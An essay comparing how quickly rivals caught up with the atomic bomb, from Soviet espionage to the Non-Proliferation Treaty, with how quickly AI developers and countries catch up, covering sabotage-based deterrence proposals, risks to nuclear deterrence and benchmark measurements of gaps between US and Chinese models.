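Before 1945, governments had to decide whether to spend a fortune on a weapon that might be impossible. In 1939 a French physicist estimated that a bomb would need 44 tons of uranium-235, or 13 tons with a casing that reflected neutrons back into the uranium. The next year two physicists in Britain estimated "a pound or two". The French estimates were far too high and the British one was too low. A British report in 1941 also underestimated the cost of the factories by a factor of more than 40.

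Hiroshima removed the largest uncertainty, which was whether a bomb was feasible. Ord describes this knowledge as a single bit of information, but a very valuable one, because a government that had it knew its money would not be wasted. The CIA historian Donald Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, calls it an "incalculable" advantage for the Soviet Union. It also helps explain why secrecy could not preserve the American monopoly for long. Even before Hiroshima, many Manhattan Project scientists believed that any modern industrial state could eventually build a bomb, because the physics was no secret and the hard part was the engineering.

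The American government then published some of the engineering. The Smyth Report, released three days after the bombing of Nagasaki, described how to separate uranium and make plutonium, but left out the design of the bomb. One sentence in the first edition mentioned reactor poisoning, a build-up of by-products that can stop a reactor. Officials removed that sentence from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the editions line by line, noticed the omission and realised that reactor poisoning was an important problem.

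#### Uranium, plutonium and factories

A country can get the explosive material for a fission bomb in two ways. It can separate uranium-235 from natural uranium, which is hard because uranium-235 makes up only 0.7 percent of the total and is chemically identical to the rest. Or it can make plutonium in a reactor and extract it chemically, which is much easier. But plutonium requires an implosion bomb, in which precisely shaped explosives crush a sphere of plutonium from all sides, and that was extremely hard to design.

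Both routes needed enormous plants, which a rival would have had to build even with perfect blueprints. Oak Ridge, where the Americans separated uranium, took 60 percent of the Manhattan Project's budget, and the plutonium works at Hanford took 20 percent. Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs, took 4 percent. The project employed about 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944.

The Soviet Union also needed uranium. By the end of the war the United States and Britain controlled about 90 percent of the world's high-grade ore, and from 1946 they and their allies restricted exports of equipment that could be used to process it. The Soviet Union often had to use ore that was only 1 or 2 percent uranium. It also took uranium from defeated Germany. Igor Kurchatov, the head of the Soviet programme, thought this had brought forward its first plutonium reactor by about a year. The controls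 probably slowed the Soviet Union down, but uranium is too common in low-grade ore for anyone to monopolise it permanently.

### How much time did spying save?

Soviet agents collected about 10,000 pages on the British and American work. In 1943 they reported that a reactor could run on natural uranium and would produce plutonium suitable for a bomb. Soviet physicists had wrongly concluded that a reactor needed enriched uranium, because they had considered only a uniform mixture of fuel and moderator (the material that slows the neutrons). Once they knew that the Americans and British were using natural uranium, they almost immediately found the right arrangement, lumps of uranium spaced in a lattice. In 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist working at Los Alamos, supplied a very detailed description of the implosion bomb. The Soviet bomb of 1949 closely resembled it.

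Estimates of the time that spying saved the Soviet Union are similar. Gordon Dean, the chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, put Fuchs's contribution at one to two years, according to a November 1950 news report in Papers Past, *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy*. OSTI gives "a year or two" for wartime espionage as a whole, and Ord finds that one to two years is the usual estimate. If these estimates are right, the Soviet Union would have tested its bomb between August 1950 and August 1951 without spies. The lag would have been 61 to 73 months, so spying shortened it by between a fifth and a third.

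This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because later writers may have repeated earlier guesses. One historian whom Ord cites bases his estimate of two years mainly on the gap between March 1943, when the Soviet Union learned about plutonium, and August 1945, when it could have read about it in the Smyth Report. But the Soviet programme had 20 scientists and very little uranium, so it could not have made full use of those two years. On the other hand, designing an implosion bomb without help might have taken the Soviet physicists a long time, since it had been hard for some of the best scientists in the United States.

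Spying did little to help the Soviet Union build the hydrogen bomb. Fuchs had last worked on it with the Americans in 1946, when they were pursuing a design that later failed. Wellerstein and Geist find nothing in the declassified Soviet documents to suggest that spies revealed the two-stage design that worked. They think Soviet scientists probably reached it through the Sloika, by asking what could compress its layers better than chemical explosives. The Soviet lag behind the United States was still 12 months shorter than for the fission bomb.

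China's scientists searched for clues to the hydrogen bomb in every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945, which they carried away from a Beijing library by the jeepload. According to Zhang, they found only a sentence about a "brilliant idea" by the American physicist Edward Teller, which didn't explain the idea. They had somehow obtained a Soviet layered design, but it didn't lead them to a solution. They found one in Shanghai in the autumn of 1965, during about 100 days of calculations. A programmer entered 20 times too much fusion fuel by mistake, and the computer predicted an enormous explosion. The error showed the group how strongly the explosion depended on the fuel's density, and the physicist Yu Min then worked out how to use the energy of a fission bomb to compress the fuel.

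Chinese scientists found the central idea for the hydrogen bomb themselves, within 13 months of China's first fission test. Zhang is right that this breakthrough came without foreign help, but his claim that China built the bomb without it leaves out the Soviet advice and equipment China received in the 1950s, before Moscow ended its assistance in 1959. The scientists also knew that others had succeeded.

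### How governments misjudged their rivals

#### The German bomb

Many scientists joined the British and American programmes because they feared, with good reason, that Germany would get the bomb first. Researchers in Berlin had discovered nuclear fission, and Germany had a secret military project by April 1939, before the American government had any programme. Germany also had the money, since it spent more on its V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

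By 1942 Germany had decided against a project on the American scale. Half of its nuclear physicists whose work was cited before 1933 had emigrated. Those who remained mismeasured how well graphite slows neutrons, so they relied on heavy water from a plant in Norway, which the Allies repeatedly sabotaged. They never got a reactor to sustain a chain reaction. Steury writes in passing that the physicist Werner Heisenberg was on the verge of building a bomb when the Americans captured him, but that claim is hard to reconcile with this record.

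The British and Americans made little effort to spy on the German project until after the invasion of France in 1944. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb two months later. Albert Einstein, who had signed a letter urging President Roosevelt to take up the subject, later said that if he had known the Germans would fail, "I would have done nothing". Ord thinks the decision to race was reasonable given what the scientists knew, because a German monopoly would have been so terrible. That reasoning doesn't excuse the failure to check whether Germany was still racing.

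#### The Soviet bomb

American analysts made the opposite mistake with the Soviet Union, expecting its bomb too late. In October 1946 the CIA's forerunner expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. The declassified *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, from July 1948, was more specific but less accurate. It gave mid-1950 as the earliest date that was even "remotely possible" and mid-1953 as the most probable. The CIA repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

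The analysts had relied on pre-war geological surveys, which showed too little uranium in the Soviet Union for a large programme. But a chemical engineer reported that a plant in Soviet-occupied Germany was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, when American production was 3 to 5 tons a year. The analysts worked out that the only plausible use for so much calcium was extracting uranium metal, and that it was enough to produce up to 60 tons of the metal a month. They still decided that the known reserves couldn't support such a programme, because they did not know about the deposits that the Soviet Union was already mining in the Urals.

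The CIA's most probable date for the first Soviet atomic bomb was 46 months too late. Spying sped up the Soviet program by one or two years, which explains at most about half of that error. According to the National Security Archive, the CIA's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, still argued that his agency had been wrong by only "a few months". He could argue this only by counting from the earliest date in the forecast.

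#### The missile gap

After Sputnik, Americans feared that the Soviet Union would soon have far more intercontinental missiles than they did. In 1958, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union could have 500 by 1961 or 1962. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged the fear by boasting about his missiles, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign.

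In September 1961, after the first photographs from spy satellites, a secret American estimate cut the number of Soviet intercontinental missile launchers to between 10 and 25. The missile gap was in America's favour. The Soviet Union had the better start in rocketry but had chosen to build few of its first missiles, which were large, expensive and slow to prepare for launch. Analysts had confused what the Soviet Union could build with what it was building. The United States continued its own expansion even after the new estimate, eventually deploying 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and the Soviet Union built up its forces in turn.

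### The failed plan for international control

Some of the scientists had hoped to prevent the race. In 1944 the Danish physicist Niels Bohr urged Roosevelt to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it. Roosevelt was interested, but the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, rejected the idea. Ord points out that, in hindsight, telling the Soviets would have revealed little, since their spies were already sending the secrets home.

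In June 1946 the American delegate Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with a plan for an international authority that would control uranium and other raw materials and run all dangerous nuclear activities. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, and no country could use its veto to escape punishment for breaking the rules. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of what scholars have learned from the nuclear precedent, reports that the Soviet government saw the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent. Concerns about sovereignty, American secrecy and domestic politics also weakened support for it.

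The timing was also bad, because the Soviet Union was already working at full speed on its own bomb. A country that expects to catch up within a few years has little reason to accept rules that would keep it behind. This is a problem for Aschenbrenner's proposal that America first build a large lead in AI and then negotiate from strength.

### Why the bomb did not spread further

In March 1963 President Kennedy told reporters that there might be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. At the time there were four: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. By the end of 1975 China and India had also tested bombs, and Israel almost certainly had some. *Chinese nuclear weapons 2025* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) counts nine nuclear-armed states, these seven plus Pakistan and North Korea.

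Kennedy was arguing for a treaty to limit nuclear tests, and he said this would happen "unless we are successful". His forecast was therefore partly a warning, and governments acted on it. But it shows how many countries a well-informed person thought could and would build the bomb.

Most countries that could have built nuclear weapons did not. Canada took part in the wartime research but never built its own weapon. Sweden worked towards a bomb for about two decades before giving up in the 1960s. West Germany and Japan had the necessary industry and scientists, and Japan has since accumulated tonnes of separated plutonium.

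The bomb also became easier to make after 1945. Small teams in the Soviet Union and the United States built working gas centrifuges, which separate uranium about 50 times as efficiently as the wartime methods. Yet five countries tested a bomb in the first 19 years, and only three more have done so openly in the 62 years since. If ability had been the main obstacle, the spread should have sped up.

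#### South Africa

South Africa is the only country that built its own nuclear weapons and then gave them all up. It made six uranium bombs in the 1970s and 1980s, while its government was isolated because of apartheid and afraid of Soviet-backed forces in southern Africa. It had its own uranium mines and its own enrichment method, so foreign restrictions could not stop it.

President F. W. de Klerk ordered South Africa's bombs dismantled after taking office in 1989. By then Cuban troops were leaving Angola, the Cold War was ending, and de Klerk wanted to bring the country out of isolation. The government probably also did not want to hand the bombs to its successor. South Africa joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. De Klerk revealed the programme to parliament in 1993, and international inspectors could check what had happened to the material. The case is unusual and other countries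 can't easily copy it, but it shows that a country can give up a capability once its reasons for having it disappear.

#### Materials, alliances and the treaty

Controls on materials have mostly delayed countries seeking a bomb rather than stopping them. A country that wants a bomb must get uranium and build a reactor or an enrichment plant. This takes years, and other governments may notice. India made the plutonium for its 1974 test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, and exporting countries then agreed on stricter rules. Pakistan got around these rules with stolen centrifuge designs and a network of foreign suppliers, and tested its bombs in 1998.

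Alliances reduced the number of countries that wanted nuclear weapons. In a passage printed with Zhang's history, Nicola Leveringhaus writes that China's first test in 1964 probably strengthened demand in the region for American protection, though many Americans had expected China's neighbours to build bombs of their own. Japan stayed under American protection and built no bomb, while India, which had no comparable guarantee, built one. The United States also used the threat of withdrawing its support to stop secret weapons programmes in South Korea in the 1970s and in Taiwan in the 1970s and again in 1988.

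The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968 and took effect in March 1970, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In return, they got access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the nuclear powers to negotiate on disarmament. Researchers whom Hatz reviews think this bargain succeeded where the Baruch Plan had failed because the two superpowers could by then destroy each other, and both gained from preventing other countries from getting nuclear weapons. The treaty also let the superpowers keep their own.

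It is hard to measure how much the Non-Proliferation Treaty achieved, because the countries that least wanted a bomb had the least reason to refuse it. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003, three years before its first test. But inspections can help a great deal when two neighbours would each rather go without the bomb if the other did, a situation game theorists call a stag hunt. Argentina and Brazil both had secret nuclear programmes in the 1970s and 1980s. In 1991 they set up a joint agency to inspect each other's plants, and neither has built a bomb.

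## Where AI development resembles the nuclear arms race and where it differs

The Soviet Union matched the American atomic bomb in about four years, and most countries never built one. Whether AI developers will follow either pattern depends on how alike the two technologies are. Hatz reviewed 43 scholarly works that draw on nuclear history for lessons about governing AI, found by searching academic databases and the web for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation" together with "artificial intelligence", then checking references. Hatz excluded works that mentioned the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory, or that made no recommendation about AI. Scholars who think the comparison is worthless are unlikely to have written works that met these criteria, so we can't infer from this sample how many experts reject it.

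Some of the 43 works cover the first years of nuclear technology and the early attempts to control it, and others cover strategy between hostile states. Many are about treaties and international bodies, especially the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The rest, mostly recent and fairly optimistic, draw on fields such as nuclear power for domestic rules on testing, liability and accident reporting.

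Hatz's main finding is that the differences between the two cases can be instructive. Most studies of an "IAEA for AI" stress its limits, because inspectors can track uranium but software is hard to monitor and changes quickly. This difference has led several researchers to ask whether inspectors could track chips instead. The nuclear case also provides a vocabulary for deterrence and shows that serious people once considered proposals as bold as the Baruch Plan. This is a good defence of using the analogy to design policy, but it helps less with forecasting, because the nuclear lags are a guide to AI only if the two cases are alike in whatever sets the pace.

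### What a rival has to build

A government could get the bomb only by deciding to build it, and most decided not to. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, call AI a general-purpose technology, useful in almost every industry. The most important use of nuclear physics, by contrast, is a weapon, and nuclear power supplies less than 10 percent of the world's energy. Because AI is so widely useful, rivals that only want a better product to sell may reach the dangerous capability anyway, so they should catch up faster than countries did with nuclear weapons.

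A bargain like the Non-Proliferation Treaty would be harder to make for AI. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that a country can run a power reactor without making bomb-grade material, so suppliers can sell it fuel on the condition that it doesn't make any. No such line separates peaceful AI from dangerous AI. A model that helps chemists find new drugs could also help a terrorist make a neurotoxin. The nuclear line is less sharp than Klyman and Piliero suggest, since India got the plutonium for its first test from a reactor supplied for peaceful use. But inspectors can at least measure how far a country has enriched its uranium.

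A general technology can also take a long time to have its full effect. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defence analyst Iskander Rehman cites the political scientist Jeffrey Ding's work on how electricity and the internet took years or even decades to spread through economies. A government might therefore have a model as good as its rival's long before its army or factories can use it well.

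#### Copying

Stolen bomb plans saved the Soviet Union an estimated one to two years, but it still had to find uranium and build reactors. Someone who steals a model's weights has the finished product, though they still need chips to run it and may not know how to build the next version. Because a model is software that can be copied, theft should let a competitor catch up much faster in AI than it did with nuclear weapons.

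Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, argue that a leader that speeds up often causes its rivals to speed up too. Their main example is OpenAI's o1, a model released in September 2024 that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release showed that the approach worked, much as Hiroshima showed that a bomb was feasible. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. The timing alone doesn't prove that o1 led to R1, since DeepSeek may already have been working on the idea.

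Some leads have lasted for decades. Arbel and Tokson give the examples of stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method for printing the most advanced chips. Those leads depend on factories, huge investments and manufacturing skills that are hard to write down. Advances in AI spread more easily, through papers, products and researchers who change jobs.

#### Chips and uranium

Horowitz and Kahn think AI has no scarce ingredient, like plutonium or enriched uranium, that a few governments can keep from everyone else. Advanced chips come closest. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominates their manufacture and depends on machines from one Dutch company, ASML. But smugglers have taken advanced chips into China, Chinese companies may eventually learn to make their own, and better algorithms reduce the number of chips a developer needs.

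The contrast with uranium is weaker than Horowitz and Kahn suggest. Uranium ore is common, and the hard part in the 1940s was building the plants that turned it into bomb material. Chip factories resemble those plants. Controls on uranium and equipment delayed the Soviet Union without stopping it, and controls on chips could plausibly do the same to a competitor that is behind in AI.

A bomb uses up its plutonium, but a developer can use the same chips to train one model after another. Chips are also harder to detect because they give off no radiation. The need for chips therefore probably delays competitors less than the need for bomb material delayed countries without their own plants, though it should still delay them more than if AI were only software. The delay should be longest at the frontier and shorter for older capabilities that developers can reproduce with less compute.

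### Who builds it and who can see it

The first nuclear bombs were government projects, whereas in 2023 companies worldwide built 51 notable AI models and governments built two, according to Klyman and Piliero. Private ownership should help competitors catch up faster, because it creates several rivals within one country, each with its own investors and each able to hire the others' staff. In *Against historic normalization*, the economic historian Adam Tooze relays a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Stopping the AI boom might crash it, which gives companies and governments a reason to continue that is unrelated to security.

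Americans often describe AI as a new Manhattan Project. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) mentions a 2024 report to Congress that recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire advanced AI, and a February 2025 speech in which US energy secretary Chris Wright called the race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy, and that the government needs time and space to deal with the threats from advanced AI.

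Gibbons finds one part of the comparison helpful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can similarly decide alone to release a model that might later help its users harm millions of people. But only the president can order an American launch, while several companies can release models of similar ability.

Public release is a reason to expect faster catch-up in AI. The American government published the Smyth Report, but it never sold atomic bombs to the public. A follower in AI can buy access to the leader's product, study its answers and train on them. If the leader releases the weights, the follower can start from the model itself. A company that keeps its best model for its own staff or a few chosen partners, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, is a little more like a government with a secret stockpile, because followers lose some of this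 help.

Secrecy makes progress harder to see. In 1949, American and British aircraft used paper filters to collect radioactive dust from the first Soviet nuclear test. Even then, Rehman writes, some senior officials in Washington did not want to believe that the American monopoly had ended. He expects no equivalent way to detect superintelligence, and thinks governments may take time to agree that it has arrived.

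After governments sign an agreement, they still have to check that each side complies. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes two Soviet missiles that looked identical from outside, though a 1987 treaty banned only one of them. Inspectors told them apart by measuring the neutrons from their warheads. For AI models, researchers have no comparable measurement of potential harm that experts on both sides would accept.

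If a leader hides its progress, its rivals could take more or less time to catch up. A follower that doesn't know what the leader has achieved has nothing to copy and may not know which approach worked, which should slow it down. But a government that can't see its rival's progress may imagine the worst and hurry, as Americans did when they feared a missile gap with the Soviet Union. So far, the leading AI companies have sold access to most of their advances, which makes AI easier to follow than a secret weapons programme.

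### Thresholds and the finish line

A country either has a nuclear weapon or it doesn't, and Horowitz and Kahn argue that even an old, crude one changes how other countries treat its owner. In their view, AI becomes gradually more valuable as models improve, but merely having a model doesn't transform a country's position. They allow that superintelligence might be an exception.

The nuclear case was less clear-cut than this. The Soviet Union's first bomb did not give it an arsenal that could survive an attack, and both superpowers spent decades building more. Still, a follower could decide that it had enough. China first tested a bomb 19 years after the United States and did not need to match the American arsenal to deter an attack. On a continuous scale, a follower may reach any particular level quickly and still be behind because the leader has moved on. Individual capabilities should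 therefore be easier to match, and full parity harder to reach. But some dangerous capabilities may have thresholds. A better model elsewhere does not protect a poorly defended hospital from a model that can already break into it.

Arbel and Tokson conclude that the AI race has no finish line. The space race, to which the White House's AI Action Plan compared it, had a Moon landing that showed everyone who had won. In AI, companies trade places on the leaderboards and customers switch to whichever model is cheaper or better. Arbel and Tokson argue that even a military lead would be temporary unless the leader used it to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or frighten it into permanent submission. They think politicians who want any of these outcomes should say so openly.

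Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, think a decisive lead is possible. Their argument depends on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help and each generation designs the next. A country that starts first could pull far ahead of a rival only months behind. It could then invent weapons faster than anyone could respond, perhaps including defences that make its rivals' nuclear missiles useless.

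Arbel and Tokson respond to this kind of argument by saying that returns usually diminish as a technology develops, and that chips, factories and electricity would limit how fast AI could improve itself. They say a durable lead would require exponential growth. Even exponential growth would not be enough by itself. Suppose the leader's AI doubles in ability every month once it starts improving itself, and the follower's AI begins the same process six months later. Once both are under way, the leader's AI is 64 times as capable on any given date, but the follower's still reaches every level six months later.

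The leader could make its lead permanent only by acting against the follower during those six months. Arbel and Tokson accept that a country could win for good by disabling its rival, and Hendrycks and Khoja fear that outcome. They disagree about whether AI could give one country the power to disarm another that has nuclear weapons. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, partly because many Chinese nuclear systems, like American and Russian ones, are not connected to networks that an AI could attack. Nobody has built an AI system that could settle the question, but a government might act on the fear of being disarmed well before anyone does.

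A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, argues that if both governments believe the winner takes everything, each may deploy an unfinished and unsafe system to stop the other from deploying first. They would do so even knowing the risk was high, because a disaster would hurt both while defeat would hurt only the loser. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, this is a race with enmity of at least 1, meaning that each side considers losing no better than a disaster, whereas a government that cared more about survival than about rank would choose differently.

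### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose in *Superintelligence Strategy* that governments use the fear of losing such a race to prevent it. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, in which neither nuclear power attacks because the other could still strike back. Under MAIM, a country that tries to get superintelligence for itself should expect its rivals to sabotage the project.

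A government would carry out the threat in steps, starting by spying on the rival's project and warning the rival. If the project continued, the government could secretly interfere with a model's training, then openly attack the data centre's computers, and as a last resort bomb the building. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is feasible now because the largest data centres are expensive, hot and hard to hide underground, security at most AI companies is poor, and the chip supply chain is easy to disrupt. In their view, governments will consider sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, but clear warnings, inspections and agreed limits would make them less likely to do so in a panic.

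Under MAIM, states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it is finished, whereas under nuclear deterrence they threaten to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja compare MAIM to American action against Iran's nuclear programme, but Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to retaliate. A country that bombed a Chinese or American data centre would be attacking a nuclear power, which raises a doubt about the whole plan.

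#### Would it work?

Peter Wildeford, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, is one of several critics of MAIM. He and Oscar Delaney doubt that the United States or China could gain a decisive advantage when they are probably only months apart, and a country that doesn't fear its rival gaining one has little reason to risk sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an overwhelming one. Wildeford and Delaney also think a victim might not know who had attacked it, which would weaken any threat to retaliate. Hendrycks and Khoja reply, reasonably, that MAIM doesn't need retaliation. A developer that expects sabotage has a reason to hesitate even if it can't tell who would do it.

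Timing is a harder problem. In *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says the key assumption is that there is a level of AI progress others can watch for and interrupt before it leads to systems smarter than people. He argues that a recursion might take only days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections give months to years, and that governments could choose an earlier warning sign if necessary. But an earlier sign would be harder to agree on, because ordinary commercial research would be more likely to trigger it.

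According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), stability requires each side to be able to see what the other is doing and to sabotage it. Governments could improve both abilities, but developers could also make their projects harder to attack. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if AI projects became resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the situation would be dangerously unstable.

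Hendrycks and Khoja therefore want countries to avoid protecting their projects in ways that rivals would see as a drastic escalation. *Superintelligence Strategy* also calls for better protection of model weights so that criminals and terrorists can't steal them, and these two aims partly conflict. A company can encrypt its weights against theft without putting its data centre inside a mountain to guard against sabotage. But a network that keeps thieves out will also keep out many saboteurs, so a government that secures its networks to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities would make deterrence by sabotage harder.

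Rehman and colleagues raise a simpler objection. A country threatened with sabotage loses about as much by giving up its project as by continuing and being sabotaged, so it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful, because the developer would have to spend money on defence, might choose a less alarming method of research and would reveal its intentions if it ignored repeated warnings. Their answer supports using the threat to delay a rival more than to deter it. The delay might be valuable, but a government relying on it would need a plan for when its rival kept going.

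### Could an AI lead weaken nuclear deterrence?

*An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, June 2026) argues that the size of the AI gap matters even without superintelligence. In Pimpale's account, no nuclear power has tried to disarm another because the attacker would have to destroy almost every submarine, mobile launcher and missile silo within minutes, before the other side could fire, and shoot down whatever survived. It would also have to overcome the taboo on using nuclear weapons. Pimpale thinks these tasks have been physically possible but too expensive, and that AI could make them affordable by the mid-2030s.

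His main tool is the cost-exchange ratio, which compares what one side spends on a weapon with what the other must spend to counter it. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the defender must spend ten times as much as the attacker to keep up. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 while the rival's missiles still cost $1 million, the defender can afford to build more interceptors than the rival can build missiles. The leader could then put tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit and use radar satellites and underwater drones to follow the rival's submarines.

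The estimate of how much AI could save is the weakest part of the argument. Pimpale uses the accounts of two American rocket companies, which spend 28 to 48 percent of their money on research and development and another 21 or 22 percent on administration and sales. The remaining 31 to 51 percent goes on making and launching the rockets. If AI did everything else for free, the $10 million interceptor would cost $3.1 million to $5.1 million, which is still more than the missile. The interceptor's price would have to fall tenfold to match the missile's.

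Pimpale expects further savings on parts and production. He notes that a star tracker, a sensor that determines which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000, although its components may cost only a few thousand. AI might also design a much cheaper kind of interceptor. But his example depends on the price falling a hundredfold, and the accounts of two young rocket companies don't support a drop close to that size.

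Rehman's Modern War Institute essay gives another reason for doubt, which is that the side hiding its weapons can use AI too. It could send out underwater drones that imitate missile submarines, feed false images to satellites or make convincing decoys of mobile launchers. Both armies in Ukraine have made such decoys of other equipment. Rehman expects the advantage to pass back and forth between hiders and finders, with neither keeping it for long.

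How well a country could protect its nuclear weapons from a rival with more advanced AI depends on how far behind it is. The rival would need years to build a constellation of satellites and tens of thousands of interceptors, and the country behind would see many of the launches. If its AI were six months behind, it would have time to develop decoys with nearly the same tools, but if it were five years behind, it might not. A close follower therefore makes a disarming attack less likely to succeed, although in Armstrong and colleagues' model it also makes the leader reckless.

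This complicates the case for a longer American lead. Anthropic hopes a lead of 12 to 24 months would give democracies time to set rules. A Chinese government that feared for its nuclear deterrent might use that time to build more missiles, put them on higher alert and prepare to launch them at the first warning. It could also try to sabotage American AI projects. Pimpale thinks a treaty could limit satellites, interceptors or the compute used for military research, but the leading country would have little reason to sign it. China's fear could start an arms buildup even if the savings he predicts never happen.

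## Benchmark measurements of the gaps between developers

A benchmark is a standard set of problems that researchers give to AI models to compare their performance. Benchmark scores are the main public evidence of whether and how soon rivals reach the leader's level. They are weaker evidence of whether a rival has the same dangerous capability, because most benchmarks test general skills such as mathematics and programming.

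No single benchmark stays useful long enough to measure the AI race. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, finds that benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near 100 percent and the test can no longer rank them. To measure the race over a longer period, researchers need a way to compare a model tested on an old benchmark with one tested only on a newer, harder benchmark.

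### How the Epoch Capabilities Index works

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) uses Item Response Theory, a method from education for comparing students who took different tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) set out how to apply it to AI. Suppose model A took both an old test and a new one, model B took only the new one, and model C took only the old one. A's two results show how much harder the new test is, so researchers can put B and C on the same scale.

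Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula, which has three unknowns:

- *C* is the model's capability, which is its ECI score.
- *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, on the same scale.
- *α* is the benchmark's slope, or how sharply it separates weaker models from stronger ones.

The model's expected score on the benchmark is 1 / (1 + e^(−*α*(*C* − *D*))). If *C* equals *D*, the expected score is 50 percent. The benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but WeirdML has a slope of 0.08 and ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. A model with an ECI of 140 should get 39 percent on WeirdML and 25 percent on ARC-AGI. A model with an ECI of 150 should get 59 and 72 percent. ARC-AGI is therefore better at separating two models near 145, but it barely separates models far above that level, which all score near 100 percent, or models far below it, which all score near zero.

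A computer estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once by finding the values that best fit all the results. It uses only the benchmark scores, not who built a model, when, or with how much compute. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to be eligible. Epoch then sets the scale so that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, has 130 points and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150.

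These two anchors are arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a gain of 5 points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was new. The time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model can complete in about half of its attempts. By that rule, a model 8 points ahead could handle tasks about three times as long.

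Another way to judge a gap is to compare it with the usual speed of progress. Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released early versions of o1, the first reasoning models. Non-reasoning models had been improving by 6 points a year.

Epoch changed its statistical method in November 2026. The new Bayesian method gives the probability that one model is better than another. The change moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about 1 point on average, so the older measurements are still useful.

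### The leading companies

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, scored a record 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. At 14 points a year, the 5-point difference is a little over four months of progress.

Anthropic's lead lasted about a week. By 17 November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied Fable 5.2, and *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) describes them as the two models at the top of the index. OpenAI can't have done four months of work in eight days, so it must have been far along with its own model when Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Because the leading companies develop their models in parallel, the short lag between them doesn't show how long a company would need to copy an advance it had not been working on.

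Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon had scored 166 by 23 October, level with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so Google lagged by at most 52 days at that level.

First place has changed hands several times, though OpenAI has held it most often. Of the thirteen models that set or extended the record for reasoning models between September 2024 and June 2026, ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic.

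The models' ranking also depends on the skill tested. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) splits the index by subject. GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 in mathematics but 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1's 167. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) uses a different benchmark, which covers fields such as chip design, biology and finance. It ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but calls it bad at software engineering.

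Small differences in score are not fully reliable, because Epoch recalculates every score when new results come in. Lee reported 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1, but in later editions of the index their scores were 169 and 166. Comparing scores from the same edition avoids most of this problem.

### The United States and China

American companies have built every model at the frontier of the index since 2023. Epoch AI found that Chinese models were seven months behind on average, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day, Epoch took the best Chinese model's score and measured the time since the best American score was last no higher, treating scores within 1 point as equal. The longest gap, 14 months, was in May 2024, when a Chinese model first caught up with GPT-4.

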